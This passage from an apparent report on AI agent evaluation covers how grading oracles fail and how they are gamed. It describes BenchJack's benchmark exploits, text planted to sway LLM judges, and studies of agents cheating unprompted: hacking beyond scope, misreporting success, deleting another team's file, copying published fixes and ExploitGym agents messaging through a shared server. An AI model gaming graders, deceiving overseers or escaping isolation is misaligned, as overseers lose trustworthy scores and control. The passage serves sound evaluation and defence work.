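A known-answer control tests the verdict, but an oracle can return the right verdict and still corrupt what the next program reads. Chen therefore added five checks on the state of the environment:

- Scoring must leave the state unchanged.
- Scoring the same work twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which the oracle scores conversations must not matter.
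- If scoring crashes halfway, the oracle must restore the state and report the error.
- After the session ends, the environment must still hold what the agent left, with no added actions.

The last check flags τ-bench's original function in every task Chen sampled, without using another harness. None of the five checks requires a human reviewer or a language model call.

Known-answer controls are still necessary. An oracle that passes everything but changes nothing would satisfy all five checks.

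### Breaking things on purpose

Chen also used *fault injection*, deliberately breaking oracles to see whether this audit would detect the defects. The seven kinds of fault included an oracle that always returns a pass, one that ignores the database and one that restores the state only when nothing goes wrong. Chen wrote 21 variants and tried each on τ-bench's shop tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial domain, for a total of 63 cases.

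The audit detected 56 of the 63 altered oracles and raised no alarm on the repaired, unaltered one. In six cases, separate tests did not show that the altered oracle behaved differently from the original, so Chen prefers the figure without them, 54 of 57. The three clear misses were the same variant, one in each domain. Because this variant suppresses its own errors, the check on crashes finds no crash to examine and records "not applicable".

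Outside those cases, Chen also found that τ-bench looks for a required number anywhere in the agent's reply, so when the right answer is 708, it also accepts 1708 or 7080. The audit missed this because none of the controls contained a nearly right number. Because Chen wrote all the faults, the detection rate may not hold for bugs that other people introduce by accident.

The method also failed to transfer to AppWorld, a separately developed benchmark. An auditor needs the correct final state to confirm that an oracle accepts correct work. AppWorld builds that state only inside its own run loop, and Chen could not reconstruct it from the log of tool calls. Three of the 21 tasks set aside for the test looked usable, but only because of errors in the reconstruction. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld.

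Testers can also check the oracle directly by injecting faults into the work instead of the oracle. In the importer's marketplace, a tester could copy a working invoice program, make one copy reverse the sign on credit notes and another drop the last page of each invoice, and count how many damaged copies the oracle still passes.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, did this on a large scale with KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write small programs for graphics processors. Its oracle runs each program on a few random inputs and accepts the output if it is close enough to the reference. Du and colleagues introduced faults into correct programs for 188 problems and kept the 7,384 faults that they could expose with a valid input. The oracle missed 1,248 (16.9%). It missed only 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but 78.6% of faults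 in numerical precision.

In one problem, the program has to turn a list of 393,216 numbers into shares that add up to 1. The average share is about 0.0000025, but the oracle's precision check allows errors of up to 0.01, so a program that returns only zeros passes.

More random inputs would not expose some faults, because the official inputs all lie between 0 and 1 and can never reveal that a program mishandles negative numbers. More extreme inputs can lead to correct programs being rejected. This happened 107 times when Du and colleagues reconstructed a published testing recipe that uses such inputs, because harmless rounding differences grew beyond the tolerance. Inputs chosen to expose particular faults worked better. Two per problem caught 94.8% of faults that had not been used to choose them, compared with 82.9% for the five official random inputs.

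### Noise averages out, bias does not

JCGM, the international committee that publishes the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Systematic error, in the definition JCGM gives, stays constant or varies predictably. An agent's score *x* in one run is then

*x* = *t* + *b* + *e*,

where *t* is the rate at which the agent really succeeds, *b* is the oracle's systematic error for that agent, and *e* is random error, which averages zero over many runs.

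Random error can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent gain of two or three points from a single run may be luck. Averaging repeated runs reduces this error. If single runs are independent and have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. When *s* is 1.5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

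Running a grader repeatedly doesn't correct its systematic errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined a grader that accepts an answer only if it matches the answer key exactly. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Many of the rejected answers were paraphrases, which the grader would reject again on every run. An LLM judge's verdicts can vary between runs, and averaging them removes that variation but not the errors the judge makes consistently.

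With many runs, the measured gap between agents A and B approaches

(*t*A − *t*B) + (*b*A − *b*B).

If an oracle inflates both agents' scores equally, the systematic errors cancel and the comparison is still sound. In Chen's experiments, though, the fault added about 9.1 points more to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score than to Qwen3.7-Plus's, which turned DeepSeek's deficit of 8.8 points into a lead of 0.3. More runs on the same faulty harness would have made that false lead look more certain.

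Systematic error can penalise success. The faulty VLA-Arena evaluator penalised a robot for "fallen" objects only when the robot completed its task, so a more capable robot received more false penalties. Jiang scored identical runs of two robot models with the faulty evaluator and a later version. Both report a cost, and a lower cost is supposed to mean safer behaviour. The faulty version gave π₀ a cost of 6.4 and SmolVLA 3.9, while the later version reversed their order, with 1.1 for π₀ and 15.3 for SmolVLA. Jiang does not treat either order as a sound safety ranking. Of the leaderboard's 30 entries, 26 have figures consistent with the faulty version, though this doesn't prove that they came from it.

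The most capable agents can also lose points by finding solutions that the designers did not expect. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that differed slightly from the expected one, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. After people corrected these verdicts by hand, the maintainers declared CORE-Bench Hard solved.

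Repairing a faulty oracle doesn't always change the ranking. When Song and colleagues repaired the robot checkers and rescored the same runs, up to 9.1% of a model's verdicts changed, but the models stayed in the same order on all three benchmarks. Results on individual tasks changed much more. In one task, the robot has to press a bell, and the old checker accepted a gripper that stopped above it without touching it. After the repair, one model kept all its successes, another fell from 95% to 20%, and a third model lost all of its successes. *Faster and Better?* (2026) reports that bug fixes did change the ranking on a different robot benchmark, raising one method's success rate on a set of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2% and moving it from last place to first.

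### Testing an oracle before relying on it

An operator can run most of these tests before the oracle decides any payment, and should do so in this order:

1. Write down what the oracle reads, when it reads it and what it changes while scoring. Save the agent's final state first, and start every scoring from a fresh copy.
2. Score work with known answers: no work at all, a confident message with no work behind it, a half-finished job, a nearly right number, the reference solution and a valid alternative. Investigate every wrong verdict before going on.
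3. Compare the state before and after scoring. Then score the same work twice, change the order of the submissions, and force an error halfway through.
4. Damage good work in many small ways and count the false passes for each kind of damage. Break a copy of the oracle too, to see whether steps 2 and 3 catch it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing an oracle with unusual inputs before training on its scores, and comparing it with a stricter version to find cases worth inspecting.
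5. Ask people to judge a sample of real work without showing them the oracle's verdicts. Count false passes and false fails separately for each agent, since an average over all agents can hide a bias towards one of them.
6. Run each agent several times and treat differences within the noise as ties.
7. Record the oracle's version with every score, keep the evidence, and repeat the tests whenever something changes. A task can change after its release even if nobody edits it, for example when a website or software package that it depends on changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that took place after its release. The maintainers reviewed the proposed repairs and released those they accepted as version 2.1.

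## Where a scoring pipeline can be gamed

An agent or owner that gains from a higher score has a reason to look for gaps in the oracle, including ones that an agent doing honest work may never run into. The table sorts these gaps by what the oracle wrongly trusts and gives an example of each from the importer's marketplace.

| What the oracle trusts | How the importer could lose $500 | Repair |
|---|---|---|
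| An environment the agent can alter | The submitted program runs on the grading machine and changes the recorded results | Separate environments for running and grading |
| Answers within the agent's reach | The correct ledger entries are in a folder the program can read | Hidden tests, with new invoices for each job |
| The agent's own report | The agent writes that it tested credit notes, and the judge awards the points | Independent evidence, such as the trial ledger |
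| Text that addresses the judge | A comment in the code asks for full marks | Treating the submission as data, never as instructions |
| A check that never examines correctness | The oracle confirms only that the output has 200 rows | Checks on the values themselves, tried out on worthless submissions |
| Repeated scoring | The agent resubmits after every small change and keeps whatever scores higher | Limits on queries, less detailed replies and an unseen final test |

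Weak points can also combine. Internet access may do no harm until the answers appear online.

### Full marks for no work

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight widely used agent benchmarks. They built an automated program that tried to score as high as possible without doing any of the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored about 100% on six benchmarks, 98% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and 73% on OSWorld (jobs on a desktop computer).

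In May the team published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks in three stages. It maps the places where the evaluator handles anything the tested agent controls, searches the benchmark's code for eight known kinds of flaw, then builds and runs an exploit. On ten benchmarks it found 219 distinct flaws, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine. The exception was AgentBench, a mixture of very different tasks, where the score stayed below 90%. OSWorld was among the nine, a worse result for that benchmark than in April.

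The number of flaws in a benchmark was a poor guide to how much its score could be gamed, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task. A benchmark could have many small bugs that hardly changed its overall score, while one shared flaw could expose nearly every task. Most of the flaws behind the largest exploits arose because the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, or because the evaluator accepted output that the agent could influence.

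SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to Python projects, runs its tests in the same container as the agent's changes. The evaluator first restores the original test files, but it leaves other files that the agent has added. An added file can change the reported results, even if the tests themselves are good. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, the exploit used reference answers that an agent could access during the run.

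### Possible exploits and actual behaviour

These figures measure how far benchmarks can be gamed, not how often models game them. BenchJack had the benchmark's source code, a list of known flaws and an instruction to score without solving any tasks. A model in an ordinary run is given a task and usually tries to do it. A hack rate of 100% therefore does not show that any published score is false.

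Each exploit in the audit had to go through the benchmark's official entry point, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a run, so a model that found the same exploit could use it. At least one model has used a similar one. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but about a quarter of its correct answers were copies of the real repair, which it found in the project's version history. Measuring how often models do such things would require experiments on the models themselves.

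The possibility alone is a problem for a marketplace, because an agent's owner can study the oracle for weeks before submitting anything. Once the owner finds a shared flaw, they can use it on every job.

### Patches and redesigns

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. A second coding agent patched each one against the exploit, and BenchJack then attacked again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. Only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

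The four benchmarks that responded well were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could find exploits for fewer than 10% of their tasks, and for none on WebArena or OSWorld. The attacker and the defender both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so a different attacker might still find exploits that both had missed.

A patch can close one route from the agent's files to the test results, but as long as they share a container, there will probably be others. The lasting fix is to run the submission in one environment, copy out its results, and grade them in another where the agent's code never runs. If the grader has to run that code, for example on hidden invoices, it should do so in a separate sealed environment that holds neither the answers nor the record of results. An operator who can't rebuild the oracle has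 to rely on audits and penalties to deter gaming.

Separation also helps keep answers from agents, but only while the agents can't learn them another way. Public tests end up in training data and online discussions, and agents learn about private tests by submitting repeatedly. The importer's marketplace would need fresh invoices for each job, written by someone who doesn't supply the agents.

### Judges that accept the agent's account

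Moving an LLM judge to another machine does little good if the judge still reads the agent's own account of its work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 800 recorded runs of agents using websites. Each record contained screenshots, the agent's actions and its stated reasoning. The experimenters rewrote only the reasoning and gave both versions to nine judge models.

In one run, the agent had to book a hot-spring hotel from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed the run because the date was wrong. When the agent's commentary was rewritten to include a remark that the system had confirmed the correct date, the judge passed the run, although the screenshots and the click were the same.

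Invented progress of this kind worked best, raising the rate of false passes by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without any new false claims, typically added 5 to 10 points. The judges' accuracy on the original runs did not predict how much the rewriting would affect their verdicts, so an operator who measures only agreement with human graders could easily choose a vulnerable judge.

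Warning judges in the prompt not to trust the agent's reasoning only partly solved the problem. The increase in false passes shrank from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Judges that resisted manipulation better also tended to reject more good work.

An agent can also mislead a judge without anyone rewriting its words. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judge models could tell real successes from runs in which the agent failed but declared success. It used runs from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench and tried five judge models, each with five kinds of prompt. The measure was the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full specification of the correct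 result.

The judges did even worse at comparing false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it had not finished. They scored between 0.18 and 0.30, far below guessing, because they usually rated the honest failure as worse. An oracle like this rewards agents for hiding their failures, and training on its scores would presumably teach them to do so.

Most of these judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones do better on some tests, but Im's comparison showed that even GPT-5.6 Sol can miss forbidden changes. It is safer to score evidence the agent did not write than to rely on a newer judge. If agent 37 reports that it tested credit notes, the oracle should run the program on a credit note and check the ledger.

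### Text that addresses the judge

A submission can contain text meant for the grader, such as a note that the answer has already passed review. This can sway a language model grader because the model receives its instructions and the submission as one stream of text, with nothing firmly separating them.

Current general-purpose judges are fairly resistant to notes addressed to the evaluator. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports tests in which such notes often made these judges more accurate. The accuracy of Haiku, Anthropic's small model, rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, which suggests that it treated the note as evidence against the answer. But the same kind of note reversed 24% to 33% of the correct verdicts of Kev-4B, a small model specialised in making such decisions. When Kev-4B scored answers one at a time, answers that simply claimed to be right reversed about a quarter of its correct verdicts.

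An operator scoring thousands of low-priced jobs would want small, cheap judges, so resistance in the largest models is only partly reassuring. Even the largest models have other biases. *To Jev or Not to Jev* also found that rewriting an answer in an angry or sad tone could affect the verdicts of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus.

The harness treats a submission as data by marking where it begins and ends, neutralising any text that imitates those marks, and telling the judge to follow no instructions between them. It can also remove whatever the judge doesn't need, such as the programmer's comments when the judge is checking how a program handles currencies. These steps don't guarantee that the judge will obey, so an operator still has to test it on both good and bad submissions that contain instructions to the judge. A judge that automatically punishes such instructions could fail an honest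 invoice program that contains a similar sentence for a legitimate reason.

### Answers with nothing in them

Some submissions pass without containing any work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and replied only with openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge was supposed to compare each reply with the correct answer, which was in its prompt, but it kept rewarding these openers.

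Zhao and colleagues sent ten empty replies, including a blank space and a single colon, to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these replies 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4% and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time. One model trained specifically to verify answers still accepted a blank space on 66.8% of questions from MATH, a set of school mathematics problems.

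Two common precautions, having the judge reason before its verdict and taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the problem substantially. Retraining helped most. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten replies, although these were not in the training data. The main exception was that the larger judge accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on one set of questions. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders.

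Ordinary scoring programs have the same weakness when they look for a keyword, count rows or confirm that a file exists. Such gaps were among the more common flaws that Wang and colleagues found in their audit, though most were hard to exploit across many tasks. The do-nothing submissions that testers use to find honest errors also expose many of these gaps and take almost no effort to run.

### Agents with a scoring tool

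Even a correct and well-protected oracle reveals something about its scoring criteria with each score it returns. An agent that can query it often enough may learn what it rewards without learning to do the job.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents a tool that scored their current submission against the reference solution as often as they liked. Two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, used it in 4,800 runs on four tasks from astronomy and genomics. The tool was meant to help, and with it both models scored higher on every task and predicted their own results more accurately.

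Wiedmann and colleagues then looked for runs in which the agent was probably searching for a higher score instead of checking its method. They flagged a run if the agent called the tool at least five times and, for at least half of the repeat calls, had only edited files since the previous call, without running any code. They flagged 210 runs (4.4%). Most were on a task of estimating galaxies' redshifts (a measure related to distance), where 10% to 15% of runs were flagged and the agent called the tool up to 111 times in a single run.

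Leaving out the flagged runs barely changed the average results, so the search does not explain the tool's benefit. However, the rule misses an agent that reruns its code between calls while tuning it to the reference, and one that gains something from four calls. The models in the experiment also had no training on the tool's scores, and agents with such training might search more often.

How fast a score gives away the answers depends on how much detail it has. One of the tasks has 152 questions with four options each, so there are 4¹⁵² possible answer keys. If each reply gives the number of correct answers, it has 153 possible values. To work out the whole key for certain, an agent needs *n* calls such that

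153ⁿ ≥ 4¹⁵²,

which means at least 42. If the tool replied only "pass" or "fail", the minimum would be 304. An agent that wants just a few extra points needs far fewer calls in either case. An operator can therefore cap the number of calls, return less detail, and base the payment on a final set of tests that the tool never uses.

### Isolating the oracle from a long-running agent

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026), Park and Choi measured what an isolated oracle adds. Their agent repeatedly edited a web application's sign-up pages to attract more users. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the published pages: a clear button or call to action, page size, number of steps and text length.

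The agent and the simulator ran in separate containers, on networks with no connection between them. They shared only the folder of published pages, which the simulator could read but not change. Park and Choi tested this separation. Before every run, a trusted program fetched a secret string from the simulator's network, and the agent's container had to be unable to get the string over the network or find it in its own files. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

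One experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, with three runs of six changes each. The pages began with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Who decides | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Real improvements rejected | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 44% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The isolated simulator | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

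The simulator's record is perfect by definition, since its own count is the standard. The stronger model made errors even though it read the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was prompted to demand evidence and reject by default. It had no way of knowing how this group of simulated users would respond. On a control task, where success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, the same model accepted no useless changes. A better judge would therefore not have been enough on the first task, because the material it read didn't contain the evidence it needed.

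Park and Choi also tried telling the agent only whether the simulator had accepted a change, without the numbers. In this small test, the average result was 110.0 sign-ups, close to the 113.0 with full feedback.

The study acknowledges that isolation leaves some problems unsolved. The agent might get around the barrier through links between files in the shared folder, and its files could contain text aimed at the judge model. Over a long enough run, it might also work out the simulator's formula from the numbers returned. The standard itself may also be poor. When the agent removed the step that confirms a user's email address, sign-ups rose and the simulator rewarded the change. The judge model had rejected a change of this kind because it would bring in unverified users, and a real business might well prefer that verdict. The study is a pilot, with one agent model, one main task and three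 runs per arrangement, and the size of the differences depends on the weights chosen for the four features.

### Scripted cheats that must score zero

Isolation protects the final result, but many jobs also have rules about how an agent reaches it. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, November 2026) describes a way to score both in reinforcement learning (RL). The agent can act only through channels recorded by a separate program, which it can't reach. That program cryptographically signs each command and network request before it takes effect, so later changes to the record are detectable. It also signs a record whenever anything opens a forbidden file. After the run, a verifier without network access calculates the reward from the signed record and the final state. It never reads the agent's transcript. If the agent fails any requirement, the reward is 0.

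Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs scripted solutions through the same system and requires honest ones to score 1 and cheats to score 0. The three released tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats, which include faked test results, reports of checks that never took place, and secrets sent out in disguised form. Most of the cheats do the whole task correctly and add one violation, so a score of 0 shows that the grader caught that violation rather than an unrelated mistake.

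All 40 cheats now score 0, but some fooled early versions of the graders. One grader accepted a faked test run, and another gave full marks to a script that hid a secret by writing it backwards. A hostile review on 22 November found that a program could also recognise the test data and return a prepared answer. Some honest work scored 0 in the trial runs. Ghosh fixed each fault and kept each new cheat as a permanent test, which is good practice for anyone who runs an oracle.

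The record also revealed violations that a check of the final state would miss. In one task, an agent has to replace a leaked password-like key without opening a file of other services' secrets. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 opened that file in 11 of 24 runs. Typically the agent searched the whole project for remaining copies of the old key, and the search opened the forbidden file too, so this was not obviously an attempt to cheat. After Ghosh added a paragraph to the instructions saying that such searches counted as opening the file, the models opened it in none of 24 runs. The new paragraph changed both the rule's wording and its position, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

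The method needs three extra containers per run and has known gaps. The verifier would miss an encrypted secret, and it checks only certain lines of the agent's report. One known, narrow cheat in the test-reporting task still passes. Ghosh found no rewarded shortcut in 127 runs of Opus 5.5 on eight tasks, but only one of those tasks is public, and the model had not trained against the graders. Ghosh warns that a model trained against them might find holes that ordinary runs do not.

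## How often agents game their graders

BenchJack cheated because its developers told it to. Agents also cheat when nobody asks them to, and in 2026 several organisations measured how often.

### Breaking the rules of a hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill. In each test, the agent has to exploit weaknesses in a simulated computer system to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden there. Each task has rules about what the agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that all five models it covered tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

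AISI counts an action as cheating if the agent uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it either falls outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it includes agents that misunderstood the rules. Some agents searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines other than the target, including the ones they were running on, or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer.

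An LLM judge read the reasoning and actions in each run and flagged cheating. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had found. Because the judge misses some cases, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. The rates include both successful and failed attempts to cheat. Staff read transcripts by hand before AISI publishes any score for a model's abilities, and as far as they know, none of those scores includes a successful cheat.

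More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI takes this to mean that cheating depends on the developer's training methods as well as the model's ability.

The agents' own accounts were unreliable. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Often an agent mentioned the action but described it as allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. The reasoning that models wrote while they worked was not much better evidence. It often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases an agent considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI had full access to this reasoning for only three of the five models. A year earlier, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025)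 had similarly found that models disavowed cheating when asked about it but still cheated on tasks used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Looking up the repair

Programmers have already fixed the bugs in the SWE-bench benchmarks, so an agent with internet access may be able to cheat by finding the published repair. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, measured how often this happens. Cursor had a model read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running at its highest effort setting. This auditor model saw the task and the transcript but not the result. It judged that 63% of the successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix. In 57% of all the runs, the agent found the repair on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the repair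 in the project's version history.

Cursor then built a stricter harness, which removes the version history before the agent starts and blocks internet access except to approved sources of software packages. The table compares scores under the two harnesses on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs in several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Points lost |
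|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The standard harness overstated Anthropic's progress. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under it, but by only 6.0 under the strict harness.

Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% under the strict harness. If 63% of its successes were retrieved, they made up about 55% of all tasks, yet the score fell by only 14 points. The agent could presumably have fixed most of those bugs without looking them up. How much cheating raises a score is therefore more useful than how often it happens to a buyer who wants to know what an agent can do. Some of the drop may not come from cheating either, because the strict harness also blocks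 honest research, such as reading a library's documentation.

Whether looking up a fix is cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A programmer who finds a published fix for a customer's bug has done the job. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this, and objects only when the score is meant to measure the ability to work out a fix.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because Composer 2.5 competes with Opus. But Composer's drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, was the largest in the study, and it came last of the 18 configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual under the strict harness. This makes it less likely that Cursor designed the comparison to embarrass competitors. The size of the gaps still depends on Cursor's choices, especially its prompts. Attempts to cheat became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

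### Cheating on everyday tasks

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how models behave in safety tests. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Under the test's definition, an agent cheats if it interferes with the scoring, meets the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a limit it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this.

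| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates are imprecise because there are so few scenarios. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates means little, but imprecision on this scale can't explain the difference between 4% and 63%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they would call the same actions cheating. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations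 to AI developers.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under Cursor's strict harness, which suggests that it gained almost nothing from looking up repairs. But METR found that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, another set of tasks, often by trying to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes this figure. Both results can be right, because the tasks differ and Cursor measured the change in score, while METR measured how often the model tried to cheat.

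The share of runs that a test flags as cheating depends on four things:

flagged share = *o* × *c* × *d* + (1 − *o* × *c*) × *f*,

where *o* is the share of runs that offer an opportunity to cheat, *c* is how often the agent takes it, *d* is the share of cheating runs that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. Suppose an agent takes one opportunity in five. If half the runs offer one, and the detector catches 60% of cheating and raises no false alarms, the test reports 6%. If every run offers one and the detector catches 90%, the test reports 18% for the same agent. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs would give an agent that never cheats a rate of 1%, which is more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%.

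The studies differ in all of these respects. AISI's tasks require agents to hack, so forbidden hacking differs only slightly from the assigned work. Cursor's main figures are benchmark points rather than the share of runs with cheating. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents multi-step jobs with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Its reward hacking rates for 13 models range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

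*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. The 2% rate doesn't show that agents are more honest at work than in tests, because it counts only severe cases and includes sessions that may have offered little reason to cheat.

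Detection is a large source of uncertainty. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tried three ways of counting cheats on programming problems: hidden tests, an LLM judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Cheats are harder to find in long transcripts. HackBench, a benchmark from Meta, consists of 169 transcripts with a median length of over a million characters. They contain 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. The researchers inserted the cheats in most of the transcripts. According to a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, the best model tested, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 at finding the exact commands. F1 penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. Finding the exact command is harder than noticing that a run contains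 cheating somewhere, so the result doesn't give the error rate of a detector like AISI's.

A tester can avoid most of this uncertainty by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a benchmark of command-line tasks. Every agent then has the same opportunities, and nobody has to interpret a transcript to count the exploits used. The resulting rate covers only the planted exploits, though, and an agent might find others.

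### Tasks that no honest work can pass

Cheating is especially common on tasks that an agent can't do honestly. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the position, and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs (Ward, 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*).

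Impossible tasks make cheating easy to detect, because an agent can pass only by cheating. Agents probably cheat less often in normal work, where an honest attempt might succeed.

Test designers also create impossible tasks by accident. AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, so that nobody could solve it. The agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, but it failed and did no damage. AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

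### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a flag as proof. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to the agents' attempts to get past the grader.

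Some of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible because they involved weaknesses that nobody could exploit as the task required. The benchmark's developers had included these unintentionally, since it isn't always easy to tell whether a weakness is exploitable. From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. Many of them, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat through a server that supplied their software packages. The server didn't isolate its users, so agents noticed traces of each other's activity, and one began leaving messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

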